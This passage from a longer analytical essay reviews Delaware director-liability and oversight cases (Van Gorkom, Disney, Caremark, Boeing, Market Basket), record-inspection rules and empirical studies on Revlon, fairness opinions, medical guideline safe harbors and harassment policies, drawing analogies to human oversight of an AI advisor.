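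Boards kept producing paperwork even after the threat of damages was gone. Directors still wanted protection against injunctions, and Macey and Miller predicted that company lawyers would push for extensive records to protect themselves against malpractice claims. Boards held longer meetings, kept fuller minutes and bought more *fairness opinions*, in which an investment bank states that a price is fair to shareholders.

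Macey and Miller doubted that any of this made directors think harder. They wrote that bankers' opinions were notorious for reflecting what management wanted. In one earlier Delaware case, the bank had brought its opinion to the directors' meeting with the price left blank. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, believe that boards do a better job than before *Van Gorkom* and that lazy, inattentive directors have become extremely rare. They offer no data, and their law firm acted in several of the cases they discuss. Later studies of fairness opinions provide better evidence than either side's impressions.

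### Disney: far short of best practice, but no liability

Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood talent agent, became Disney's president in October 1995. The company fired him without cause 14 months later, and his contract entitled him to severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued over the hiring and the payout.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006) describes how the compensation committee approved Ovitz's terms. The committee met for one hour on September 26, six weeks after the public announcement, and also had other business. Its four members saw a summary of the terms but not the draft contract. A pay consultant was available by telephone, but nobody called him. Two members had worked through the figures with him in August, and one of them, Raymond Watson, testified that he had given the committee his spreadsheets. The trial judge,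 Chancellor Chandler, believed Watson, although the other two members could not recall seeing the spreadsheets when they testified nine years later, and the minutes did not mention any discussion of what it would cost to fire Ovitz.

After a 37-day trial, Chandler ruled in 2005 that the directors had been at most ordinarily negligent. He also wrote that their conduct held many lessons in what not to do, and hoped his opinion would inform shareholders and directors of how badly Disney's leaders had performed. The Supreme Court upheld his ruling the next year. It agreed that the committee's process fell far short of best practice, but that its members had met their duty of care.

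In both cases, people approved an expensive contract at a short meeting without reading it. The main difference was that somebody at Disney had analyzed it beforehand and could answer questions. This is a sensible place for a court to draw a line, since directors learn more in one hour with someone who has studied the numbers than in two hours without such a person. But it is a low standard for the two members who relied on their colleagues. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation (Del. 2006)*, a teaching text, calls the case the closest Delaware has come since *Van Gorkom* to making disinterested directors pay after a trial.

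Because charters could not excuse bad faith, shareholders' lawyers had begun to get around exculpation by describing careless directors as acting in bad faith. The justices also rejected this argument, holding that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Bad faith requires something worse, such as intentionally ignoring a known duty.

In *Lyondell* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the same definition to the sale of a company. Williams and colleagues note that Lyondell's directors handled the merger in some ways as Trans Union's directors had. Unlike Trans Union's directors, they won, because shareholders had to show that the directors had "utterly failed" even to attempt their duties.

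The *Citigroup* decision of the same year dealt with losses from a business risk. Shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored warning signs about investments tied to subprime mortgages, which cost it huge sums in the financial crisis. They claimed this breached the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings. Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. In his view, they amounted to saying that the bank had lost a lot of money and someone should have seen it coming, which is the kind of second-guessing the business judgment rule forbids. Skadden, a law firm, reports similar reasoning in an August 2026 ruling on Boeing.

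### A minimum standard, or only a scolding?

Some lawyers think these cases show that courts enforce a minimum of deliberation, which requires that directors know roughly what they are approving and that somebody has examined it. Prickett, who represented the Trans Union shareholders, expected *Van Gorkom* to help directors evaluate management's recommendations instead of rubber-stamping them. *Disney* partly fits this view, because the justices could have relied on the company's exculpation clause but instead examined what the committee knew and found it sufficient.

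Others think the standard is now almost impossible to enforce. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care. It adds that a court would probably not do so on the same facts today, even without an exculpation clause, because judges have kept the doctrine but apply it more gently. Courts can still criticize directors without holding them liable. Chandler hoped his opinion would be instructive, and Potter Anderson's *Disney Affirmed*, a law firm's commentary, says the Supreme Court gave specific guidance on what would have counted as best practice.

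The pessimists have the stronger argument about damages, since one case in 1985 is a weak deterrent. Judicial criticism could still deter directors through its effect on their reputation (R in the model). Few directors would want to be criticized in an opinion like Chandler's, which ran to 174 pages. But he could write it only because the case survived several attempts to end it early and went through a full trial, and most careless decisions never receive that scrutiny.

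### The rule in 2026

*Demoulas* concerned Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with 90 stores and annual revenue of almost $8 billion. Arthur T. Demoulas had run it profitably for years but resisted any board supervision. When an earlier board fired him in 2014, an employee walkout and a customer boycott nearly bankrupted the company. His three sisters, who together held a majority of the votes, later brought in three outside directors.

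In spring 2025, two people told these directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling staff to be ready to choose sides. One was a son of Demoulas's sister and worked for the company. According to the Delaware court's opinion, one director, Jay Hachigian, admitted that he could not judge how credible the reports were and had not tried to verify them. The directors suspended Demoulas in May and fired him in September.

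Demoulas argued that they should have investigated before acting. Laster replied that whether to investigate was also a business judgment. Information takes time and money to gather, and the people responsible for a decision may decide how much they need. This principle would let the benefits officer choose how many bank statements to open. Gross negligence would still be a limit, but few choices would reach it.

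The directors relied on more than two rumors, however. They had asked Demoulas for changes for months, and they first suspended him on full pay, which they could have reversed. Before they fired him, a law firm interviewed him, the directors, and 24 current and former employees. Its 36-page report concluded that he had condoned and probably organized plans for another walkout. The firm was not a neutral investigator, because it was already advising the directors on their dispute with Demoulas, but he never contested its findings.

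Laster ruled for the directors in April 2026. He accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and said that only time would tell whether firing him was wise. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that good process often decides the outcome. That is fair for the firing. The directors' process for the suspension was thin, but Laster asked only whether they honestly and rationally believed that they had to act.

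Laster was also lenient about the board's minutes. Demoulas's personal lawyer had served as corporate secretary and generally wrote them to protect management. They showed no board requests for budgets over five years, which Demoulas offered as proof that the directors had invented their complaints. Laster found other testimony more persuasive. He also didn't object to Hachigian's attempt to shape the minutes with a future dispute in mind, remarking that this is what corporate lawyers do. He could look past the minutes because he had six live witnesses, five depositions and nearly 500 exhibits, far more evidence than anyone is likely to assemble over a single benefits file.

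## How have courts judged boards that were supposed to watch for danger?

Market Basket's directors had made a decision, so the judge could examine how they made it. Many corporate disasters involve no board decision. Workers skip a safety step or managers break a law, and the directors notice only after people have been hurt. Shareholders who then sue under the duty of oversight usually claim that the directors weren't paying attention.

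Inattention is also the most likely failing in someone who oversees an AI advisor. The benefits officer formally decides every file, but when she approves a wrong recommendation, she probably either never saw the odd deposit or knew that several claimants had won appeals over insurance payouts and went on approving as before. She is less likely to have weighed the evidence and chosen badly. Directors are in much the same position, because they depend on reports from the people they oversee, and most of those reports require no action. Of a board's duties under corporate law, the duty to watch for danger is the most like overseeing an AI, although directors oversee a whole company and rarely see individual cases.

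### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark, a health-care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 1995 and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who sent it patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have caught this. Chancellor Allen approved a settlement in 1996 in which the directors paid nothing, and he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing legal violations to their attention. He also wrote that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on (quoted in Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

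The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Under the ruling, directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, typically by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, the directors must have known they were not doing their job. AmSouth's board had a working compliance program, and the court ruled in the directors' favor.

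Courts require bad faith partly because of exculpation, the charter provisions that usually prevent shareholders from recovering money for merely careless oversight. *Stone* treats a breach of the oversight duty as disloyalty, which charters cannot excuse, but the shareholder must then prove the directors' state of mind. This test is more lenient than gross negligence. An officer who sincerely believed that a glance at each bank statement was enough would pass it.

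For years, almost any reporting system was enough for a board to defeat a claim. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a board could still fail at the first step. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive listeria tests well before the outbreak became public. Shareholders obtained the board's minutes, which showed no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no regular way for managers to report on it. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to an ice cream company, and let the case go ahead.

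### Boeing in 2021: no sign that the board discussed safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where Judge Morgan Zurn applied *Marchand* in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not regularly discuss it and did not require managers to report on it, so managers mentioned it when they chose to. After the first crash, the board waited weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional.

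Zurn let both kinds of claim against the directors proceed. They had arguably set up no system for monitoring safety, and had then ignored the first crash as a red flag by accepting managers' assurances that the plane was safe. She also relied on statements by David Calhoun, the lead director, who had told journalists that the board acted promptly, although its own records did not show this. If the directors boasted of oversight they had not carried out, they presumably knew what they should have been doing. The *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* argued that the ruling rested on a partial record.

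No trial tested that reply because the case settled for $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, calls it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware. The directors' insurers, rather than the directors themselves, paid Boeing, according to the Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*.

In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to have an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, extensive safety reporting to the board, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a board chair who was not also the chief executive. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* also lists an ombudsperson program for engineers who do safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But Boeing had created the safety committee in 2019, after the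 second crash and before shareholders filed this suit, so the committee cannot be credited entirely to the lawsuit. New York's comptroller, whose pension fund had sued, hoped the reforms would help protect the public from "future tragedy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*.

### Boeing in 2026: 23 committee meetings and a missing set of bolts

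On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace the rivets, Boeing's workers had to open the plug by removing four bolts. They closed it again without putting the bolts back, inspecting the work or recording the removal. An FAA audit then found 97 alleged breaches of the rules at Boeing and Spirit.

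Shareholders sued again. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability when a company fails again after promising reform. The case went to the same judge, Zurn, who dismissed it on August 13 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

This time the records showed that the board had discussed safety at every meeting and that its Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders listed 95 pages of reports to the board and argued that nearly every report was a red flag. Zurn answered that their argument would turn Boeing's thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." In her view, the reports contained at most "yellow flags."

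A warning counts as a red flag only if it makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The directors must also have seen it, and it must concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Zurn also distinguished legal violations from ordinary business risks, on which courts defer to directors.

Zurn found that none of the warnings met these requirements. The board knew that Spirit was delivering defective parts, that Boeing was doing a lot of repair work and that many of Boeing's workers were new. All three problems contributed to the accident, because inexperienced people had opened the plug to repair Spirit's rivets, but Zurn classed the problems as business risks. The missing record of the bolts' removal was a legal matter. Reports in 2022 and 2023 had told the board that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action,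 but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew these concerned removal records. Zurn therefore held that the directors had not received that warning.

Concluding that the board had advance notice of everything that contributed to the accident would be partly hindsight, because the reports covered so many topics that they would have matched almost any manufacturing failure. The FAA's letters are stronger evidence of notice. A director who learns that a regulator has opened formal investigations can ask what they are about, but if she does not, her ignorance helps her in court. Ignorance did not help Trans Union's directors in the same way, because under the gross negligence standard failing to ask can itself be a breach.

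Zurn's treatment of "stamping" is even more relevant to hollow records. Boeing workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and some were doing so incorrectly. The board's reports described root-cause analysis, new training and better tracking, but they also showed that noncompliance had stayed steady from 2021 through 2023 and that the measures had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Zurn saw an ongoing risk that managers were addressing, rather than a violation that required the board to act. Directors could therefore rely on managers' accounts of their efforts to fix the factory's records, even after reading for two years that those records were unreliable.

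This leniency makes sense because managers would write fewer candid reports, and directors would learn less, if every such report could become evidence against the board. Zurn's ruling lets a board ask for bad news without adding to its liability each time it gets some. But managers write the reports and naturally follow each problem with a plan to fix it, so the problem will rarely look like a red flag, even if last year's plan did not work.

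### Did the first case produce oversight or a defense?

Lawyers immediately took the ruling as a lesson in documentation. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress the value of detailed records that show an engaged board. They are partners at Sullivan & Cromwell, which represented Boeing and the directors. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) likewise advises boards to record their engagement with risks as it happens. Ervine quotes the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), which describes a good-faith effort, "appropriately documented", as protection against liability.

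In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden think that the court took a narrower view of red flags in the Boeing case than in other recent cases. They mainly contrast it with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, in which Chancellor McCormick accepted that several lesser warnings could together amount to a red flag. She also inferred bad faith from a delay of a year and a half in ending illegal practices, because the bank's board had apparently waited until it could replace the lost revenue. Records can therefore hurt directors by showing that they chose to put profit ahead of the law.

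Yim and colleagues also note that the blowout caused only minor injuries, whereas the earlier crashes killed hundreds. Zurn did not give this difference as a reason, and it should not affect a court's judgment of whether directors acted in bad faith. But the two cases differ in both the board's conduct and the harm, so comparing them cannot rule out some outcome bias.

On the favorable reading, the first lawsuit and the crashes behind it made Boeing's board pay attention, and no board can prevent every mistake in a workforce of over 150,000. The best evidence that the board was paying attention is how it responded to the blowout. Its safety committee met within a day and twice more in the next week. The factory was inspected on January 18, and some committee members had planned to join the inspection. Before the blowout, in October 2023, the board had authorized $100 million to support Spirit.

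On an unfavorable reading, Boeing learned to produce the documents courts look for. Most of the evidence that the directors paid attention consists of presentations by managers, which show what the directors received but not what they did with it. Zurn pointed out that Boeing had repeatedly postponed increases in production, but in her clearest example the managers told the board after they had already moved the dates. Hearing the news could not have changed that decision, so it does not count as scrutiny.

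A few kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- **Changed decisions.** Minutes, emails or testimony might show directors sending back a plan, asking what the FAA's letters concerned, or slowing production against managers' wishes.
- **Independent information.** Directors who heard directly from inspectors or factory workers could have checked what managers told them. Boeing had a channel called Speak Up for safety concerns, and the committee learned in December 2023 that it had received fewer reports than the year before. That could mean fewer problems or more fear, and only someone outside the chain of management could easily find out which.
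- **Results over time.** If oversight worked, incorrect stamping and similar problems should have declined compared with Boeing's earlier record or with other manufacturers. Stamping did not. The committee also heard in June 2023 that repair work had increased since 2022, although the pandemic had disrupted the whole industry.
- **Planted defects.** Boeing ran what it called the Gold Coin program, in which it deliberately left objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them. This is a seeded error in physical form. The share of objects found would be direct evidence of whether inspections worked, but Zurn's opinion mentions only the program's expansion.

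The evidence so far suggests that Boeing's reforms were not a sham. A committee of experts that meets 23 times is likely to learn something, and the board reacted much faster in 2024 than in 2018. But Zurn did not find that the oversight was effective, and did not need to. She found that the shareholders had not alleged facts that implied bad faith, which could be true whether or not the oversight was effective.

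Zurn also ruled without hearing any witnesses. A claim for harm to a company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take over only if they show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this before they can question anyone under oath. Boeing's shareholders wanted to use documents that the company had produced in a federal lawsuit over the same accident. The Today's General Counsel article *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* reports that Zurn refused and limited them to what they had obtained by inspecting the company's records.

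### Minutes as evidence

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives shareholders a right to inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Shareholders use the documents to write their complaint, and the judge can read them to check that the complaint describes them accurately.

Missing records count against the board at this stage. If the minutes and board papers a company hands over on safety show no discussion of it, a judge may infer that there was none, because the company had every reason to produce documents that would have helped it. Shareholders got past this stage in *Marchand* and in the first Boeing case because of this inference. It is sensible but can be wrong, since a board may have a serious conversation that nobody writes down. In the model's terms, the inference raises f, the rate at which courts reject genuine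 review, for overseers who keep poor records.

Six days after the 2021 ruling, Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reminded directors that oversight is important. It added that, for litigation purposes, documenting that oversight in a form suitable for shareholders who ask for records might be even more important. Ervine suggests that a well-documented process may even persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue.

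A board's records are better evidence that oversight was missing than that it took place. When a board has every incentive to record its discussions, an empty file suggests that there were none, but a full one may only reflect good legal advice. An outsider therefore also needs documents that the company did not write for outsiders to read. In the first Boeing case, shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents, including internal emails, before they filed their full complaint, so they could compare what a director had told the press with what the board had done.

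### What shareholders can see after 2025

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records through Senate Bill 21. Section 220 had not defined "books and records", and judges could order companies to hand over emails when formal documents were not enough. The amended section lists the records that count, and for the board's work the list covers minutes, records of board actions, materials given to directors in connection with those actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must also describe their purpose with reasonable particularity and show that the records they want are specifically related to it.

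The phrase "in connection with actions taken" could matter a great deal for oversight, because directors accused of ignoring a warning typically took no action on it. A company might argue that the list doesn't cover a safety report that led to no vote, although it would still cover the minutes of the meeting.

A shareholder can seek records outside the list in two ways. If a company has no minutes or certain other formal records, a judge may order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include emails. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential, which is hard to do without having seen them.

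The exception for missing minutes favors a board that keeps complete minutes of superficial oversight over one that keeps none. A board without minutes may have to turn over its emails, while a board with complete minutes can usually turn over those alone. The minutes can truthfully state that the directors received and discussed a safety report, even if the discussion lasted two minutes and nobody had read the report.

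Delaware judges already tended to refuse shareholders access to emails when a company's formal records were adequate, so the change is smaller than it may look. Companies also had a legitimate complaint, since searching thousands of emails is expensive and many requests produce nothing useful. Under the amendments, shareholders can still use public findings by regulators, news reports and whistleblowers. The amendments also do not restrict the evidence available once a lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, though most oversight claims end before then.

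In the model, restricting outsiders to formal records lowers t, the chance that a court recognizes when a record has no real review behind it, and so weakens the reason to do a real review. No one has measured the size of this effect. The second Boeing case can't be used to estimate it, because the shareholders requested their documents before the new limits applied.

The limits on inspection are likely to last. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of Senate Bill 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), a case about the law's protections for deals involving conflicts of interest, but it did not rule on the inspection provisions. Delaware also has a commercial reason to keep them. Skadden notes that other states have been trying to lure companies away by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

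## Did rewarding the record change what boards, doctors and employers did?

Court opinions cannot show whether boards that kept better records also made better decisions, because judges see only the few companies that are sued. Studies comparing larger groups of boards, doctors and employers provide evidence on three separate questions: whether people produced more documents, whether they acted differently, and whether results improved. The first is the easiest to answer, but an increase in documents is weak evidence that behavior changed or results improved.

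### Selling a company under stricter review

The best evidence on boards comes from company sales. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 opinion in *Revlon*, a board that sells control of its company must seek the best price reasonably available. If shareholders sue, the directors must prove that they were adequately informed and acted reasonably. This form of enhanced scrutiny lets a judge examine the decision as well as the steps that led to it.

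*Does Revlon Matter?* (Cain, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,913 takeovers of American public companies worth at least $100 million each and announced from 2003 to 2017. Merger documents sent to shareholders describe the negotiations, so the researchers could count bidders and rounds of bidding. They treated *Revlon* as applying if the target's home state had adopted the rule and the buyer paid at least half of the price in cash. The averages for Delaware companies differed a good deal.

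| Takeovers of Delaware companies | *Revlon* applied | *Revlon* did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 1,061 | 200 |
| Share with more than one bidder | 60% | 32% |
| Rounds of bidding | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Days of negotiation | 140 | 96 |
| Premium over the share price 30 days before the announcement | 37% | 27% |

The rule applies because of how the buyer pays, not by random assignment, and buyers who pay cash may differ in other ways. For example, private equity firms made 23 percent of the purchases under *Revlon* and 1 percent of the others. These firms tend to go through more rounds, which explains part of the difference in bidding between the two groups. But they also pay less, so their presence cannot explain the higher premium in *Revlon* deals.

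Cain and colleagues adjusted for the type of buyer, the target's size, finances and industry, and the year. Their regression coefficient for the premium in Delaware is 3.2 percentage points. Because they coded deals under *Revlon* as 1 and the others as −1, the gap between the two groups is twice that, or about 6 points. After these adjustments, the evidence for more bidders and a higher price remains strong, but the evidence for longer negotiations is weak.

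Cain and colleagues found no significant effect on bidding or price in the eight other states that have adopted *Revlon*. They conclude that the wording of the rule matters less than whether judges will act on it. Delaware's judges hear many takeover cases and have shown that they will step in, which corresponds to a higher t in the model. Lawyers planning a sale there therefore prepare for a judge who may ask why the board did not call a second bidder.

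The comparison with other states also makes it less likely that cash alone explains the result, since buyers pay cash in those states too. But only 106 of the deals under *Revlon* involved companies outside Delaware, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. A direct test of whether the rule works differently in Delaware shows a clear difference in the number of bidders and rounds, a borderline difference in the premium and none in the length of negotiations. The evidence that the rule changed how boards sold companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised the premium. A higher premium is also partly a transfer from the buyer's shareholders to the seller's, so it shows that directors bargained harder for their own shareholders, not that the takeover was a good idea.

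Zachary Gubler reached a different conclusion in a 2019 paper on 290 deals. He found that additional bids had no more effect on the premium under *Revlon* than elsewhere, and judged that the rule had no "substantive bite." Cain and colleagues reply that his method did not account for bids and prices influencing each other. His test also misses the most likely way for *Revlon* to work, since the rule could raise prices by attracting more bids even if each additional bid raised the premium by no more than usual.

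In the *Corwin* case of 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier for boards to win lawsuits over a sale. If a majority of shareholders approve the sale freely and with full information, judges return to the business judgment rule. Cain and colleagues saw no change in bidding afterward, but their data end two years after the ruling, and habits in this field change slowly. They expected lawyers to respond by writing longer descriptions of the negotiations for shareholders, and practitioners at a 2019 conference suggested this had already begun. Boards call more bidders when judges review whether they sought a better price, but reviewing whether they disclosed everything may lead mainly to longer documents.

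Procedure is not always the weaker tool, however. Cain and colleagues cite earlier research in which two of them found that shareholders received more from buyouts led by a company's own managers when the deal included procedural protections. Some of these protections, such as a committee of independent directors that can refuse the offer, give people the power to change the result.

### What a fairness opinion is for

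*Fairness Opinions* (Davidoff, 2006) reports that after *Van Gorkom*, lawyers came to regard a banker's opinion on the price as virtually mandatory for the selling side. It cites an early draft by Kisgen and colleagues, which found that about 80 percent of targets and 37 percent of acquirers obtained one in deals announced between 1994 and 2003. A separate study by Helen Bowers put the share of targets at about 61 percent. Both figures describe the years after the ruling, so they don't show how much the practice grew, but no one doubts that the opinions became routine.

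Davidoff thinks fairness opinions have little meaning. A bank has to forecast a company's earnings and choose a rate at which to discount them, and small changes in either can change the estimated value a lot. Banks often depart from the best available methods. Many also have a financial interest in the deal, which Davidoff argues makes their discretion more dangerous. He would keep fairness opinions, but he proposes that a standard-setting body write rules for the valuations behind them and that courts stop expecting an opinion where a market has already tested the price.

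His argument concerns how banks produce fairness opinions. In the published version of *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (2009), Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song examined what happened in the deals. Opinions obtained by targets had no detectable effect on the outcome. When the acquirer obtained an opinion, the premium was lower, and lower still if several advisers gave opinions. Yet acquirers with an opinion had stock returns 2.3 percent worse on announcing the deal than acquirers without one.

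Both results for acquirers would make sense if an outside valuation helps a board resist overpaying and boards are most eager to buy one when they expect shareholders to dislike the deal. The study cannot separate the effect of the opinion from the reasons for getting it. The result for targets is stronger evidence against the idea that rewarding the record improves decisions, because the courts had the most influence on the selling side. However, if four in five targets obtain an opinion, those without one are probably unusual, which makes the comparison less reliable.

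Anil Makhija and Rajesh Narayanan's *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2007) found that shareholders on both sides of a deal marked it down when the fairness opinion came from banks advising on it, as one would expect if they knew about the conflict of interest. It also found signs that boards use the opinions as legal cover. Investors who discount an opinion are not deceived by it, so the opinions may do less harm than critics suppose. But shareholders are then paying for a document that protects the board in court and gives them little information.

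### The duty of oversight looks bigger than it is

Directors have a similar reason to document that they watch for danger. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) reports that a lawsuit over the duty of oversight now follows virtually every corporate fiasco. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023), which covers 21 trial court opinions, found that such claims were still difficult to bring. For a while they seemed to be getting easier to win, because Delaware judges refused to dismiss four of the first nine they considered after *Marchand*, the 2019 ice cream case.

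Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every oversight case that Delaware's courts have decided since the doctrine began in 1996. He concludes that the duty of oversight has changed what boards do, but that judges rarely hold anyone liable. He calls the gap between the doctrine's reputation and its force "oversizing." Boards have responded to a risk of liability that they or their lawyers greatly overestimate.

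These claims rarely reach a judgment. In a case against Meta's leaders, shareholders sought $8 billion over the company's handling of users' data. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and was perhaps the first on an oversight claim involving a director of a public company, as Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the court has since approved the settlement of $190 million, about 2 percent of what the shareholders sought.

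Counting judgments understates the threat, because a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can be expensive to settle, as it was for Boeing's insurers. Liability may be rare because boards watch so carefully that few deserve to lose, or because the test is so lenient that careless boards win too. Shiman's cases cannot show which explanation is right, because a study of court decisions includes no boards that avoided trouble and does not measure how closely directors read what managers send them.

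If Shiman is right about boardrooms, fear of liability can change practice even when liability is rare. But a board may be able to ease that fear just by keeping good minutes.

### Safe harbors for doctors who follow guidelines

Several American states came closer to a true safe harbor in the 1990s, when they passed laws that made following a clinical guideline a defense to a malpractice claim. A clinical guideline sets out what a doctor should do for a given kind of patient. The laws were mainly meant to stop *defensive medicine*, the tests and procedures that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits. For instance, emergency doctors routinely X-rayed the necks of people who had been in car crashes. Maine's guideline described when they could safely skip the X-ray, such as when a conscious patient had no neck pain and no sign of nerve damage. So the law was partly meant to reduce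 checking in cases where it did no good.

Maine's project ran through most of the 1990s. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review of the evidence for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how it worked. Doctors in four specialties could choose to join, and between 58 percent (anesthesiology) and 90 percent (obstetrics and gynecology) did. A committee made up mostly of doctors chose the guidelines. Doctors could cite a guideline in their defense, but a patient could not use a doctor's failure to follow a guideline against that doctor unless the doctor had raised it first.

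Almost nobody used the defense. After five years, insurers had reported one claim in which a doctor invoked a guideline, and by the time the law lapsed, its supporters knew of no case in which anyone had used the defense in court. The guidelines covered only about 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state. Defense lawyers had also doubted from the start that a general guideline would fit the facts of a particular case, and they feared that a jury would think less of a doctor who seemed to practice from a checklist.

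A law can change behavior without ever being used in court, so a federal agency paid for a study of how Maine's project affected obstetric care. The evaluators read medical records and surveyed doctors and hospitals. They compared four years of the project with the five years before it, and Maine with Vermont and New Hampshire. Participating doctors documented their adherence to the guidelines more than others did. Their adherence to the guideline for fetal distress, when a baby shows signs of trouble during labor, also improved more than that of the comparison groups. Cesarean sections became less common among participants, but they declined as much or more among other doctors, so the decline can't be attributed to the project. Only one doctor in five said the project had led to any change in practice, and many said they had already been following the guidelines.

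The improvement in treating fetal distress is the only sign that the protection changed care, and even that is uncertain. Nobody measured whether more babies were born healthy. The doctors who took part had volunteered, and they may have been improving anyway. The evaluators also relied partly on medical records to judge whether doctors had followed the guideline, so some of the apparent improvement could be better note-taking.

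The project may have offered doctors too little. Only 38 percent of Maine doctors thought it had reduced their risk of a malpractice suit. *Defensive Medicine*, a later review, mentions survey evidence that doctors in general do not trust guidelines to protect them. A safe harbor will not change overseers' behavior much if they doubt that it protects them. Florida tried a similar law for cesarean sections from 1994, and only 20 percent of obstetricians joined.

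Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed closed malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbor would have changed the outcome of about 1 percent of them. The article's abstract gives a sample of 266 claims, while Mello and Kachalia's later account gives 907, but both report the same effect.

The larger count generously assumed that every guideline in a national database would qualify, and even then guidelines applied to about 15 percent of the claims, or roughly 136. Doctors had followed the guideline in only half of those, and when they had, they usually won without needing a safe harbor. A safe harbor could therefore have changed the outcome of fewer than ten claims. Letting patients use guidelines against doctors would also have made little difference, adding payments in perhaps 1.6 percent of the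 claims that had gone unpaid.

The same review found a much larger possible benefit for patients. In about 4.5 percent of the claims, or roughly 41, following a guideline might have prevented the injury. One example was a patient at high risk of blood clots who should have received medication to prevent them. The researchers therefore thought that safe harbors might do more for safety than for doctors' legal bills. But because they were reviewing old files, they could estimate only what better adherence could achieve, and could not tell whether legal protection would have persuaded any of those doctors to follow the guidelines. Their findings also give a reason to doubt it, since doctors who follow guidelines already tend to win and would gain little from the extra protection.

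Medical safe harbors have an advantage over a board's paperwork because the protected step is the treatment itself, such as giving the drug or treating the distressed baby. If the guideline is good, a doctor who follows it helps the patient whether or not she thought hard about it. Mello and Kachalia mention a fear that medical societies would water down their guidelines once these could protect members in court. A doctor could then comply fully and still do too little for the patient.

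### Harassment policies and symbolic compliance

Employers have had a strong incentive to adopt formal procedures since 1998, when the United States Supreme Court decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The Court held employers responsible when supervisors sexually harass employees working under them, but gave employers a defense if the supervisor had not fired, demoted or otherwise officially penalized the employee. To use this defense, the employer must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered or to avoid the harm in some other way.

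A written policy alone was not enough for the Court. Boca Raton had one but lost, having never distributed it to the lifeguards at the beach where Beth Ann Faragher worked. The second part of the defense helps an employer only when the victim did not complain properly. A procedure that employees distrust and avoid may therefore protect a company better than one they use, unless a judge accepts that they had good reason to avoid it.

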